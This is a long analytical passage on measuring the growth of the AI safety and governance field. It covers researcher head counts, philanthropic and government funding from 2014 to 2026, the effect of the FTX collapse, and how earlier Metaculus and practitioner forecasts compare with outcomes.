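In business, "AI governance" usually means the rules, processes and tools that keep an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategy, its values and the law, which is the definition Kim and colleagues adopt. By that definition, a bank employee who keeps a register of credit-scoring models and checks that each has passed a bias test works in AI governance, and so does a hospital lawyer who reviews contracts for diagnostic software.

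These people may do more to prevent everyday harm than many researchers, but their job is to apply rules rather than to find out which rules would work. Their numbers can also grow without any increase in research, because a new law gives thousands of companies a reason to hire someone to comply with it. Counting job advertisements that contain the phrase "AI governance", or members of professional associations for such staff, would therefore mostly measure demand for compliance. If 5,000 companies each appointed one AI governance officer, those officers would outnumber everyone on McAleese's non-technical list by ten to one.

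Governance research is hard to separate from compliance work at the companies that build the most advanced models. The same person at OpenAI or Anthropic might check that a safety policy meets the AI Act's requirements and write a paper on how governments could verify an international agreement. Job titles do not show how such people divide their time, but job descriptions would help. A job that requires publications and research proposals is probably a research post, while one that requires experience with audits, privacy law and internal controls is probably a compliance post. Sorting a fixed sample of job advertisements from each year in this way would at least show which kind of job is growing faster.

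## Counting money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety and governance has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. Spending was about $1.75 million in 2014. Funders gave more than $500 million in 2025 and expected to give over three times as much in 2026. Part of this increase comes from changes in what people counted, and much of the newest money will pay for work in later years. Most totals also combine technical research with governance, training and campaigning.

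### The early figures

Farquhar's survey for AI Impacts put spending on reducing existential risk from AI at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with growth averaging 94% a year. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce this risk, including outreach and rationality training as well as research. He also included companies, assuming roughly $300,000 per researcher for salary, overheads and computing.

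Farquhar counted money in the year the work took place, so he had to estimate how quickly grantees spent it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and he assumed the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

Later estimates rely mostly on grant records. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up grants from the main funds and cites other people's estimates. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, gave about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. The 2019 figure is lower than the grant Open Philanthropy made in January 2019 to launch CSET, so 80,000 Hours must have left that grant out, spread it over several years or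 counted only part of it.

McAleese estimated that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million, for a total of about $80 million. SFF mainly distributes money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals.

### The FTX collapse

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, funded the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by September.

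Only a small part of this went to AI. The fund's June update listed 262 grants and investments totaling $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. Sixty of the 76 came from an experiment in which the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets to award. McAleese estimated that the fund had given $32 million to AI safety by August, a rate of more than $60 million a year, which is well above what Open Philanthropy gave the field in 2023.

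FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's team told recipients that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Some organisations also stood to lose money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set aside its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Nover's *Hard Numbers* reports that FTX's new managers were considering whether they could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

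The fund's awards, its payments and the money recipients kept are therefore three different totals. McAleese left out everything after 1 August, because recipients had to return many of the donations made in the three months before the bankruptcy. He warned that even his $32 million might be too high.

The collapse does not seem to have caused a long slump in AI funding. A reader of *Historical EA funding data*, a forum post that combines several funders' records, calculated that giving for long-term and existential risks was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. But the post's author did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants by subject and found that AI funding had risen while funding for the other risks had stayed about the same. These figures leave out what the Future Fund would have given later, which is probably the larger part of the loss.

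### The surge in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides the most consistent recent figures. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting organisations). Commitments grew by 109% in 2025 and were on track to grow by at least 185% in 2026, to over $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

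These are commitments, and many cover several years. Coefficient's examples include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which supports university groups and other training, received $50 million for two years. The three grants total more than $188 million, but about $83 million a year.

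If grantees spent half of every Coefficient commitment in the year of the award and half in the next, spending would be about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. It would still have grown by 160%, but the 2026 figure would be a third below the headline $1 billion.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers more funders. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, updates it regularly, and the November edition gives these figures:

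| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
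| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The total rises 3.3-fold, but some of the funders are new or have no figure for 2025. Astralis, for example, had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so its missing 2025 figure probably makes growth look faster than it was. Giving by the eight funders with figures for both years rose 2.5-fold, from $566 million to $1,436 million.

Several of the 2026 figures are also weak. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the $250 million is likely to pay for AI safety research.

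A staff member at Longview, which advises large donors, put its total giving for 2025 at over $60 million, while a later job advertisement put it at over $75 million. The second figure covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons policy. For 2026, the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates about $354 million by doubling the rise in Longview's running total over the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

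### What grant databases miss

Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because the two figures cover different things. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across catastrophic risks ($85 million). In mid-September 2026, about a month before the date of Manifund's total, the second list showed $97 million for the same year, so Coefficient evidently still moves or reclassifies old grants.

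The same two lists are least complete for recent years. By that autumn, they showed only $287 million for 2026, an apparent 30% fall in a year when Coefficient expected to commit almost three times as much as before. They did not include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

The database also leaves out most of the money that Coefficient directs for other donors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the database generally includes only grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. As Coefficient works with more donors, a database count will cover a smaller share of its giving and understate growth.

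Manifund tries to fill these gaps with its own database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 4,500 grants. By November 2026 the total was $3.5 billion, though some of the $700 million increase may be old grants found only recently. AI assigns most of Trace's subject labels, and Manifund enters its best guess for funders that do not report their giving. It estimates $25 million in 2026 for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent projects, while the bulletin's forecast is $40 million.

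### Joining the series

| Period | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | $1.75m to $6.56m | Estimated spending, including companies |
| 2019 | about $40m | Giving by effective altruists |
| 2020 | $10m to $50m | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | about $80m | Grants from three funds |
| 2025 | $566m | Grants from eight funders |
| 2026 | $1,852m | Expected grants from 13 funders |

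The first and last rows measure different things, so the 282-fold rise between them from 2016 to 2026, or 76% a year, is not a reliable estimate of growth. The first row counts spending and includes company researchers, while the last counts mostly commitments and excludes them.

Combining funding figures from different sources can give misleading growth rates, as the change from 2023 to 2024 shows. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $46 million in 2023, and Coefficient's own series begins at $168 million in 2024, an apparent rise of 265%. Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2024 that it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year, which would make the rise only 9%. Neither comparison uses the same definition in both years.

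*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, about as much as Manifund found for 2025. Comparing those two figures would show no growth between the two years, but Coefficient was probably counting donors who are missing from Manifund's list.

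The published figures imply growth of 56% a year from 2019 to 2025. If half the 2025 total came from a broader definition and better records, the rate would still be 39%. Both rates are well above the 26% to 30% growth in McAleese's technical head count, though that covers only 2022 to 2025.

Regranting can inflate a total because the same money may be counted each time it is granted. One early Oxford research centre received money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, so a careless count could include the same dollars up to three times. To avoid this, Farquhar listed the centre only once. McAleese likewise removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made up about 40% of that fund's income in 2022.

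Little of the money in Manifund's 2026 figures is counted twice. The clearest cases involve BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports and that now makes its own grants, and Manifund itself, which other funders use to distribute money. Removing both from the table would lower the total by only $19 million, or 1%.

Gifts to funders can be a misleading measure of research spending. In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than Manifund's total for all funders in 2025. McAleese left this gift out of his chart. FLI's published grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, about 1% of the gift, although FLI also spends money on its own programmes.

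### Companies and governments

McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the size of each company's safety team by the cost of an employee. He thought the estimate was probably too low because companies like OpenAI are likely to spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

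At the same costs per person ($400,000 at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic), the 85 people in his 2025 head count would cost roughly $45 million a year. Olson's count of 373 safety staff at four companies would cost about $224 million at $600,000 each. The totals differ mostly because the two counts define safety staff differently. Neither total allows for pay rises since McAleese's estimate or properly includes the cost of running experiments on the largest models.

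Companies also support outside research. In late 2023 a group of leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund, and OpenAI separately announced $10 million in grants. In October 2026 Nvidia made a much larger pledge of computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, but researchers given cash instead might not have spent that much on computing.

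In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. This was more than the $80 million that the three main philanthropic funds gave that year. Counting it all as 2023 research spending would exaggerate that year's total, because it was a lump sum for a new body that also worked on regulation and international coordination.

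Some government programmes include private money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Adding up government, company and philanthropic totals could therefore count the same contribution more than once.

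Ordinary university funding is even harder to classify. In 2022, Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, but responsible AI was only one of several priorities, such as health and defence. McAleese estimated that academic safety research received between $220,000 and $64 million a year from sources other than effective altruist funders, depending on how much related work he included. His best guess was $1 million, before adding the National Science Foundation's programme.

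### How much research the money buys

Turning a budget into research effort requires the full cost of employing someone:

full-time equivalents = annual spending / (average salary × cost multiplier)

The multiplier accounts for costs beyond wages, such as benefits, offices, travel and computing. McAleese calculated from tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, and he suggested 2 as a rule of thumb. With an average salary of $200,000, a $10 million budget would pay for 31 people at MIRI's ratio and 15 at Redwood's. Much of the difference is probably because Redwood runs experiments on AI models, while MIRI's research was mostly theoretical.

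Moves between employers can raise spending without adding any researchers. Farquhar noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his figures, perhaps with little change in output. For example, if four of 20 researchers who cost $50,000 each move to companies where they cost $500,000 each, total spending rises from $1 million to $2.8 million, an increase of 180% with the same number of researchers. Several prominent researchers did make such moves in 2016, so Farquhar warned that his figures might overstate the field's growth. But he also allowed that a researcher might be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere.

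If spending grows by a factor of B and the cost per researcher by a factor of C, the number of researchers the money can employ grows by B/C. Coefficient says it now encourages grantees to ask for more computing and for salaries that compete for top talent, so the cost per researcher is probably rising. If it rose by half in 2026, the 2.5-fold increase among Manifund's eight established funders would pay for only 1.7 times as many people.

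But some of the new money is clearly meant for expansion. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI is more than double its total support over the previous four years, or at least 2.7 times as much per year. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, so in this case funding and capacity are growing at similar rates.

The 2025 funding total seems too large for the number of people counted that year. McAleese's two lists for 2025 include 1,093 full-time equivalents, or about 850 without the main AI companies and government bodies. Manifund's $566 million would come to about $660,000 for each of those 850. At a more typical $300,000 to $400,000 per person, it would pay for 1,400 to 1,900 people. Part of the gap comes from grants that cover future years and from spending on courses, fellowships and computing. McAleese's lists also probably miss many people.

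### Who pays

Open Philanthropy gave 57% of the total from McAleese's three main funds in 2023. Under its new name, Coefficient, it gave 72% of Manifund's total for 2025, and Manifund estimates its share at 54% for 2026. The large apparent drop in concentration in 2026 depends heavily on the amounts estimated for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Without the foundation's money, and with Longview giving the same amount as in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 68%.

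There are also fewer independent donors than the list of funders suggests. SFF's main funding round grew from $34 million in 2025 to $63 million in 2026, but Tallinn's contribution stayed at about $34 million. The other $29 million came from Moskovitz, who with Tuna is also Coefficient's main source of money. He is helping to fund Lightcone Commons too, a new scheme with a selection process similar to SFF's.

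Other donors often rely on Coefficient's advice. It was advising more than 20 individuals on AI safety in October 2025, and Open Philanthropy had earlier said that each of the other donors it advised on AI governance gave far less than it did. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. These donors reduce funding's dependence on one fortune more than its dependence on one group of advisers.

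There is some sign of change. Astralis says it has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. But when Manifund first compiled its bulletin in July, it found that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time, so AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

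When one funder is this large, its staffing affects how fast the whole field grows. Open Philanthropy concluded that it had made technical safety grants too slowly in 2024, partly because it had struggled to hire senior people to make them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from one of Coefficient's AI teams, describes the same shortage. It estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

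## What practitioners forecast and what happened

Very few forecasts of the field's size survive from around 2018. To be scored, a forecast needs a quantity, a number and a date. McAleese said in 2022 that he expected about 100 safety researchers to become 1,000 "in a few years", but he gave no date, so his remark is closer to a general expectation. Targets also differ from forecasts, because an organisation that aims to hire ten people may not think ten is the most likely result.

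Two documents from 2017 contain something close to a forecast. Most of the others date from 2020 to 2022, when forecasters had already seen some of the growth.

### Spending and hiring in 2017

Farquhar's survey for AI Impacts, published in February 2017, projected that AI safety spending would reach $10.5 million that year. This was 60% more than in 2016, but slower growth than in the previous two years, when spending had roughly doubled annually. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess", particularly because he had not asked the new research centres how fast they could expand. He also left out a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning and the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute.

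No one seems to have published an independent total for 2017. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives about $9 million, but that figure comes from Farquhar's survey, so it can't be used to check the survey's forecast.

Farquhar also warned that several academic grants would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff". The warning is too hedged to score, and there is no good funding total for 2018. Any dip must have been short, because 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million of giving in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk fell from $63 million in 2019 to $15 million in 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources, 2025 and 2030*. That drop is misleading, because the 2019 figure almost certainly includes the $55 million grant that launched CSET. Without that grant, the total rose from $8 million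 to $15 million.

MIRI's forecasts of its own spending for 2016 and 2017 were too high. It spent $1.73 million in 2016, after forecasting $1.83 million. In April 2017 it predicted that it would spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, but by December MIRI (2017) expected to spend about $1.9 million. It blamed the 2017 shortfall on staff turnover, which had left it with fewer additional people than it had budgeted for.

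MIRI then set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. If it succeeded, it expected a budget of $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Its fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its most ambitious target. Two years later, MIRI reported that it had added eight research staff, only two of them in the first year. Money was evidently not the main obstacle to hiring. Farquhar had similarly thought that the new university centres would spend less than their grants allowed if they hired slowly.

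### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to divide the outcome by the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, 2 means the field turned out twice as large as expected, and 0.5 means half as large. Ratios suit growth better than differences because an error of 100 people is serious in a forecast of 50 but small in a forecast of 1,000.

A forecast's percentage error depends on the denominator. McAleese's 2022 model implied 484 technical researchers in 2025, and he first counted 620. He reported an error of 22%, dividing the gap of 136 by the count. Dividing it by the forecast gives 28%.

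Forecasts over different periods need one more step:

yearly error = (outcome / forecast)^(1/years) − 1

A ratio of 1.25 after three years is an error of just under 8% a year, and a ratio of 5 after four years is about 50% a year.

Another way to check forecasts that include a range is to count how often the outcome falls inside it. About half of all outcomes should fall between a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) checked this for 16 numerical questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Only two outcomes fell inside that range. If the ranges had been the right width and the questions unrelated, the chance of two or fewer falling inside would have been about 1 in 500. The two that did were both counts of papers, which Dillon thought easier to predict because a forecaster can get close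 by extending the existing trend.

A ratio far from 1 can mean that the field grew differently than the forecaster expected. It can also mean that whoever measured the outcome used a different definition, or found organisations that the forecaster had overlooked. The best check is to recalculate the ratio under each reasonable definition and list of organisations. If it stays far from 1 every time, the forecaster misjudged how the field would grow.

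### Researchers

McAleese forecast 1,000 technical safety researchers in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, but gave two dates. In one passage, the number grows 31% a year, from about 200 in 2022, a figure taken from a curve he fitted to past growth, to 1,000 by 2028. In another, it grows 16% a year, from about 300, his count for 2022, to 1,000 by 2030. The two paths give similar estimates for 2025 if growth is steady, 447 and 471, and both are close to the curve's 484.

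McAleese's corrected count for 2025 was 604 researchers, 1.25 times the 484 he had forecast. Most of that error was already present in 2022, because his curve started below his own data. Working backwards from 484 at the curve's growth rate of 28% a year gives 231 researchers for 2022, but he had counted 277. If he had applied 28% annual growth to the 277, he would have forecast 581 for 2025, and the corrected count would have been 1.04 times the forecast.

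He underestimated the size of the field by a fifth but got its growth rate nearly right. This was partly luck, because the 21% growth rate from his later curve would have raised 277 to only 491.

The 20 older organisations that he first listed in 2025 complicate the comparison. The next table leaves out his "Other" row, applies 28% annual growth to the organisations alone, and uses different assumptions about how large those 20 were in 2022.

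| Size of the 20 organisations in 2022 | All organisations in 2022 (FTEs) | Forecast for 2025 | Count / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety researchers | 197 | 413 | 1.46 |
| Half their 2025 size | 269 | 563 | 1.07 |
| Their 2025 size | 340 | 713 | 0.85 |

The forecast was good in the middle row, which is the most plausible. But whether it was too high or too low depends on facts about 20 organisations that nobody recorded at the time. The definition matters as much, since using the Bloomberg count of safety staff at the big AI companies instead of McAleese's estimates would make the ratio 1.84.

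It is too early to judge the forecast of 1,000. The field stood at 604 in September 2025 and would need to grow by 17% a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2028, or by 10% a year to reach it by the end of 2030. At its recent growth rate of about 30% a year, it would pass 1,000 in 2027.

### Organisations and output

McAleese counted 20 technical safety organisations in 2022 and expected 40 by 2029, or by 2030 in another passage. His corrected 2025 list contains 39 that he dated to 2022 or earlier and that were still active in 2022. Adding the Prague group and Encultured AI from his first list brings the total to 41, or 39 without the two entries that are individual researchers. By this wider count, the field had already reached or nearly reached 40 organisations when he made his forecast.

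McAleese fitted a growth rate of 14% a year to the number of organisations. At that rate, the 20 on his first list would have grown to 30 by 2025, but his 2025 list had 66 active ones, 2.2 times the forecast. Starting from the fuller count of 41 gives a forecast of 61, and the actual number was 1.09 times that. Nearly all of the error therefore came from the incomplete first list. Even 1.09 may be too high, because the 41 would leave out any groups that closed between the two counts without McAleese learning of them.

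He also expected the yearly number of posts or papers to grow in step with the number of researchers, about fivefold by the end of the decade. He based this on Lotka's law, a rule of thumb for how unevenly researchers publish:

number of authors with X publications = C / X^n

C is the number of authors with exactly one publication, and n determines how rare prolific authors are. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, McAleese used C = 80 and n = 2.3, so about 80 people had written one post, 16 had written two and six had written three. Multiplying the number of people in each group by the number of posts each person wrote, then adding the results, gives the total number of posts. Since C appears in every term, doubling C doubles the total. This assumes that n stays the same, meaning that newcomers are as prolific, on average, as the people already there.

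Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024, passing a fivefold increase about six years earlier than forecast. ETO's broad count had been growing by 33% a year, a rate that would produce a fivefold increase from 2022 by around 2028. Neither count includes the Forum posts that McAleese used to fit his formula.

### Papers on arXiv

The best-recorded forecasts are about papers. Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Its advisers included researchers from OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but the forecasts came from Metaculus users, who may not have worked in the field.

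One set of questions, starting with Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, covered the number of new arXiv papers over different periods. Explainability had a large literature of its own, so their scope was closer to ETO's broad definition than to a narrow one. Three of the questions have results, including the one-year Metaculus version and its two-year counterpart.

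| Period | Forecast | Middle 50% | Result | Result / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 | no figure | 260 | 0.91 |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 583 | 497 to 689 | 560 | 0.96 |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,184 to 1,763 | 1,211 | 0.83 |

The one-year and two-year questions closed two months into their periods, so forecasters had seen little of what they were predicting. Both results fell inside the middle 50%, though the two-year result only just did. The three results are not independent, because all the periods include spring 2021.

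Answers to the two longer questions also suggest that forecasters expected the number of safety papers to grow about three times as fast as it did. Subtracting the one-year forecast from the two-year forecast leaves 881 papers for the second year, 51% more than for the first. The same subtraction with the actual counts leaves 651, a rise of 16%. These growth rates are rough, because the periods start a month apart and medians do not subtract exactly, but the difference between them is large.

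They also forecast too many papers on other subjects. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the forecast was 1,748 papers over the same half-year and the result was 1,590, again a ratio of 0.91 (Metaculus, 2020). The forecast for all AI papers in 2019 was closer, at 27,400 against a result of 27,050, but the question stayed open until the end of October that year (Tamay, 2019).

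Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear results by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Forecasters had overestimated the number of papers and underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Prieto suspected that the number of papers over six months may depend more on the conference calendar than on underlying growth. That might explain the half-year misses, but it explains the two-year miss poorly, because a two-year period includes each annual conference twice.

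### The paper forecasts still open

The result for 2021 to 2026 is due on 31 December 2026. The final Metaculus estimate is 7,121 papers, but this is only partly a forecast, because the question stayed open until February 2025, more than four years into the six-year period. The median was 6,972 in a September 2024 snapshot and 7,063 shortly before the question closed. The middle 50% still ranged from 4,700 to 10,150, although most of the period was over. This suggests that few of the 75 forecasters had counted the papers already on arXiv.

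We can use the earlier results to calculate how much growth these totals require, assuming that the 1,211 papers roughly cover 2021 and 2022, with 651 of them in 2022, and that growth was steady from then on.

| Total for 2021 to 2026 | Yearly growth needed after 2022 |
|---|---|
| 4,700 | 12% |
| 7,063 | 35% |
| 10,150 | 56% |

At ETO's growth rate of 33%, there would be about 6,800 papers. At 47% a year, the recent rate for all papers in arXiv's main AI section, there would be about 8,700. Both totals are within the middle 50%. If papers had doubled every year, as they roughly did at the main conferences, there would be over 20,000. A result far above 10,000 would be good evidence that the wider literature also surged like the conferences, as long as the counting method had not changed.

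Metaculus's final estimate for the ten years to February 2031 is 14,500 papers, and an earlier version put the middle 50% at 8,374 to 23,400. This is hard to reconcile with the six-year estimate of 7,100. If both were right, about 7,400 papers would appear in the four years after 2026, or 1,800 a year. But steady growth to the six-year total would mean about 2,200 papers in 2026 alone, so the number of safety papers per year would have to fall starting in 2027. Different groups answered the two questions, and probably few people compared them. Steady growth of 33% would give a ten-year total of about 24,300, just above the middle 50%.

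The people who wrote the questions in 2020 set some of the limits too low. Forecasters could not go above 20,000 papers for few-shot learning, in which a system learns from a handful of examples, or above 50,000 for reinforcement learning. By early 2025 the estimates for both had passed those limits. Forecasters who had expected too many papers in 2021 apparently now expected more than the question writers had allowed for.

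### Grants

Forecasters most clearly underestimated funding. In summer 2021, ten people on Metaculus forecast how much Open Philanthropy would grant for AI risk in 2025. Rethink Priorities reported that their median was $64 million and that they gave a 10% chance of more than $220 million. The funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, listed $324 million of AI grants for 2025, about five times the median.

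This forecast was also too low under other definitions. Coefficient's own total of $351 million is 5.5 times the median forecast, and Manifund's $409 million is 6.4 times. Spreading the commitments over two years lowers the 2025 figure to about $260 million, which is still four times the median and above the 90th percentile.

Forecasts on Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) barely changed as the date approached. The question closed at the end of May 2025 with a median of $75.5 million and a middle 50% of $46 million to $119 million, even though Coefficient had committed $168 million in 2024. Only 23 people ever answered, so one likely reason for the lack of change is that some of them forecast early and never came back.

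The forecasts for 2030 look even worse. In 2021 the median forecast was $39 million, the same as the average for 2019 and 2020, and forecasters saw a 23% chance of less than $10 million. The low median surprised Dillon, who wrote the questions and the analysis. By late 2025, Metaculus forecasters had raised the median to $142 million. Coefficient now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than the $906 million that the 2021 forecasters expected Open Philanthropy to grant to all causes in 2030.

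Dillon had called the forecasts speculative and said he would trust an internal projection from Open Philanthropy much more. Even so, they show what informed outsiders found plausible. Dillon also asked whether Sam Bankman-Fried would give away $1 billion by the end of 2030, and forecasters put the probability at 62%. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt the year after the forecast. The forecasters were too optimistic about his giving and far too cautious about Open Philanthropy's.

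### Did people in the field underestimate its growth?

MIRI's spending and hiring, and all three counts of safety papers, had results by early 2023 and were lower than expected. Researcher numbers and grants in 2025 were higher than forecast. The forecasts for 2025 had more time for errors to compound, but they also covered the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and there are too few of them to separate the two effects. The two-year paper question ended less than three months after the release, too soon to show much of its influence. Prieto noted that most of the tournament's questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

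The evidence that practitioners failed to foresee the growth is weak. The strongest evidence of underestimation comes from people who may not have been practitioners. Among those who clearly were, MIRI overestimated its own growth, and McAleese's figure for researchers was too low mainly because he started from the wrong number. There is no outcome to compare with Farquhar's $10.5 million.

The scores for the surviving forecasts may still understate how surprised people were, because they don't cover governance staff. McAleese modelled only technical research, and no one seems to have forecast the number of governance staff, which grew faster than the number of technical staff on his lists.

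Funding exceeded its forecast by much more than staff numbers did, and a forecast that assumed the two would grow together would have been badly wrong about at least one of them. MIRI's experience suggests why. A donor can double a budget with one decision, but an employer has to find each researcher, and some existing staff leave in the meantime.

### What the forecasters did not foresee

McAleese expected growth to continue because he thought funding would keep rising, AI safety would seem more urgent as AI advanced, and research would become easier as existing systems came to resemble the first AGI. The funding prediction looked wrong within months, when FTX collapsed, but had held up well by 2025.

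He was right about interest too, though he described a gradual change and ChatGPT made it sudden. Safety papers at the three main conferences doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT's release would have appeared. But language models also gave researchers something new to study, and some would have entered the field for that reason even if nobody had become more worried about the technology.

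ChatGPT had less effect on McAleese's head count, which grew by 30% a year, compared with the 28% he had fitted before the release. Safety organisations may already have been hiring about as fast as they could. Or much of the response may have come from universities, which his lists cover poorly.

None of his three reasons involved governments. Without the 50 researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the ratio of the count to the forecast falls from 1.25 to 1.14. That drop overstates the institute's effect, because some of its staff would have worked on safety elsewhere.

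The forecasters of grants had a different problem because they were predicting the choices of one organisation that relied mainly on a single couple's fortune, and past totals are a weak guide to such choices. Dillon also asked forecasters whether effective altruism would have another donor in 2026 on the scale of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, in 2020. They gave it a 51% chance. The OpenAI Foundation may give about $250 million in 2026, close to the $271 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2020, but whether it counts as an effective altruist donor depends on the definition.

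## Telling a maturing field from a larger one

Most of the growth in researchers, papers and money since 2018 could have come from hiring more people to do the same work. A maturing field also changes in how it works. Its researchers come to share methods, build on each other's results and depend less on the organisations that started it. If someone copied every AI safety researcher overnight, together with their employers, collaborators and habits, the indicators that doubled would be measures of size. A change in any indicator that the copying would leave the same may be evidence of maturation.

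Paper counts can't distinguish a maturing field from a larger one. McAleese fitted Lotka's law to six months of Alignment Forum posts and estimated the number of authors with X posts as C / X^n, with C = 80 and n = 2.3. Duplicating every author would double C and leave n unchanged, so total output would double even though the field had not matured.

| Posts in six months | Authors if C = 80 | Authors if C = 160 |
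|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

Every row doubles, but about 70% of authors still write only one post, and the average number of posts per author stays the same. McAleese warned in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that more posts need not mean faster progress. Extra people help most when they can work separately on parts of a large problem.

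The exponent n is more informative than C. If n fell from 2.3 to 2, the number of authors with two posts for every 80 with one would rise from 16 to 20, so a larger share of authors would be writing regularly. But n also falls when the counting period is longer, because authors have more time to write a second post. No one seems to have estimated n for safety papers over several periods of equal length.

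### Separate groups or one network

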